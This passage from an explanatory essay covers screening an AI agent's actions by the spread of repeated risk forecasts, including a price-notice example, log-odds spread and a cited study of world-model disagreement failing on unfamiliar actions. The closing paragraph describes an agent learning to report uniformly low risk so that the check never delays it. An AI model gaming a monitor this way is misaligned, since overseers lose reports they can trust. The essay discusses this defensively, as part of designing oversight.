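The agent should send the notice under the median forecast, but sending it only breaks even under the mean. Making cautious forecasts more extreme reduces the estimated risk to almost zero, while pulling forecasts towards 50% raises it enough to make sending the notice a clear mistake. All of these methods were designed for ordinary forecasting questions, and their Brier scores on such questions are weak evidence of which is best for probabilities this low.

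The spread of the five runs is only 0.02, so a cutoff of 0.10 would not flag them. Their standard deviation in log-odds is 0.82, larger than that of runs of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. A system that screens for rare harms should therefore measure spread in log-odds, or flag any run whose forecast is above the break-even probability.

The best response is to find out whether the forecast of 0.06 came from a real problem, such as a price that doesn't match the price list, or from a misreading of the draft. Suppose there is a one in five chance that 0.06 is correct, which is consistent with the mean of 0.02. A check that settled this would let the firm send the notice in the other four cases out of five, for an expected gain of $5,000 each time. The check is therefore worth up to $4,000, since sending the notice without it has an expected gain of zero.

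### Disagreement in unfamiliar conditions

An agent may propose actions unlike any in the record used to test its forecasts, and a signal of forecast error can fail for such actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined five learned world models, which are neural networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. The five had the same design and predicted what a simulated running robot would do over a few steps. When the actions came from a controller built for the running task, disagreement among the networks had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their prediction error. When the actions were random, and so less like the training data, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080. In a follow-up, the link weakened as the robot's starting situation became less familiar, and also as its actions became less familiar.

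Disagreement did correlate with error in tests of two other designs, at 0.776 and 0.417 across a range of more and less familiar conditions. Vakalis also tried adding a measure of how far each case was from familiar conditions. This improved the ranking of errors for the first design but made it slightly worse for the other two, so a correction that works for one system may not work for another.

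The study is only an analogy for language-model forecasts. Its five networks started from different random settings and learned separately, whereas repeated runs of a language model use the same trained network. The networks' errors were distances between predicted and actual results in a physics simulator, where chance plays little part, rather than Brier scores on uncertain yes-or-no events. Vakalis could also measure how far an action was from the training data, which a firm can't easily do for a price notice given to a language model. The result is a good reason to test the spread separately on unusual actions, but it doesn't show that the spread would fail on them.

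### Using the spread before acting

A wide spread is still a reasonable trigger for an investigation, because a false alarm wastes little time. If five runs give different forecasts about the price notice, someone can spend ten minutes reading the reasons in each run and comparing the draft with the price list. A wide spread only has to accompany real problems often enough to justify those ten minutes, which is a much lower standard than predicting the Brier score.

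A narrow spread should never be enough to approve an action. The runs may share an error, the action may be unlike any in the record, or the harm may be one nobody asked the model to forecast. Even if all five runs return 0.01, the firm should still proofread the notice and try it on a small group first. An agent should need a backup and a person's permission to delete a database, whatever it forecasts.

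The firm should also keep the spread out of the agent's training. If wide spreads delay the agent's work and training rewards it for finishing quickly, the agent could learn to give the same low estimate of risk on every run.
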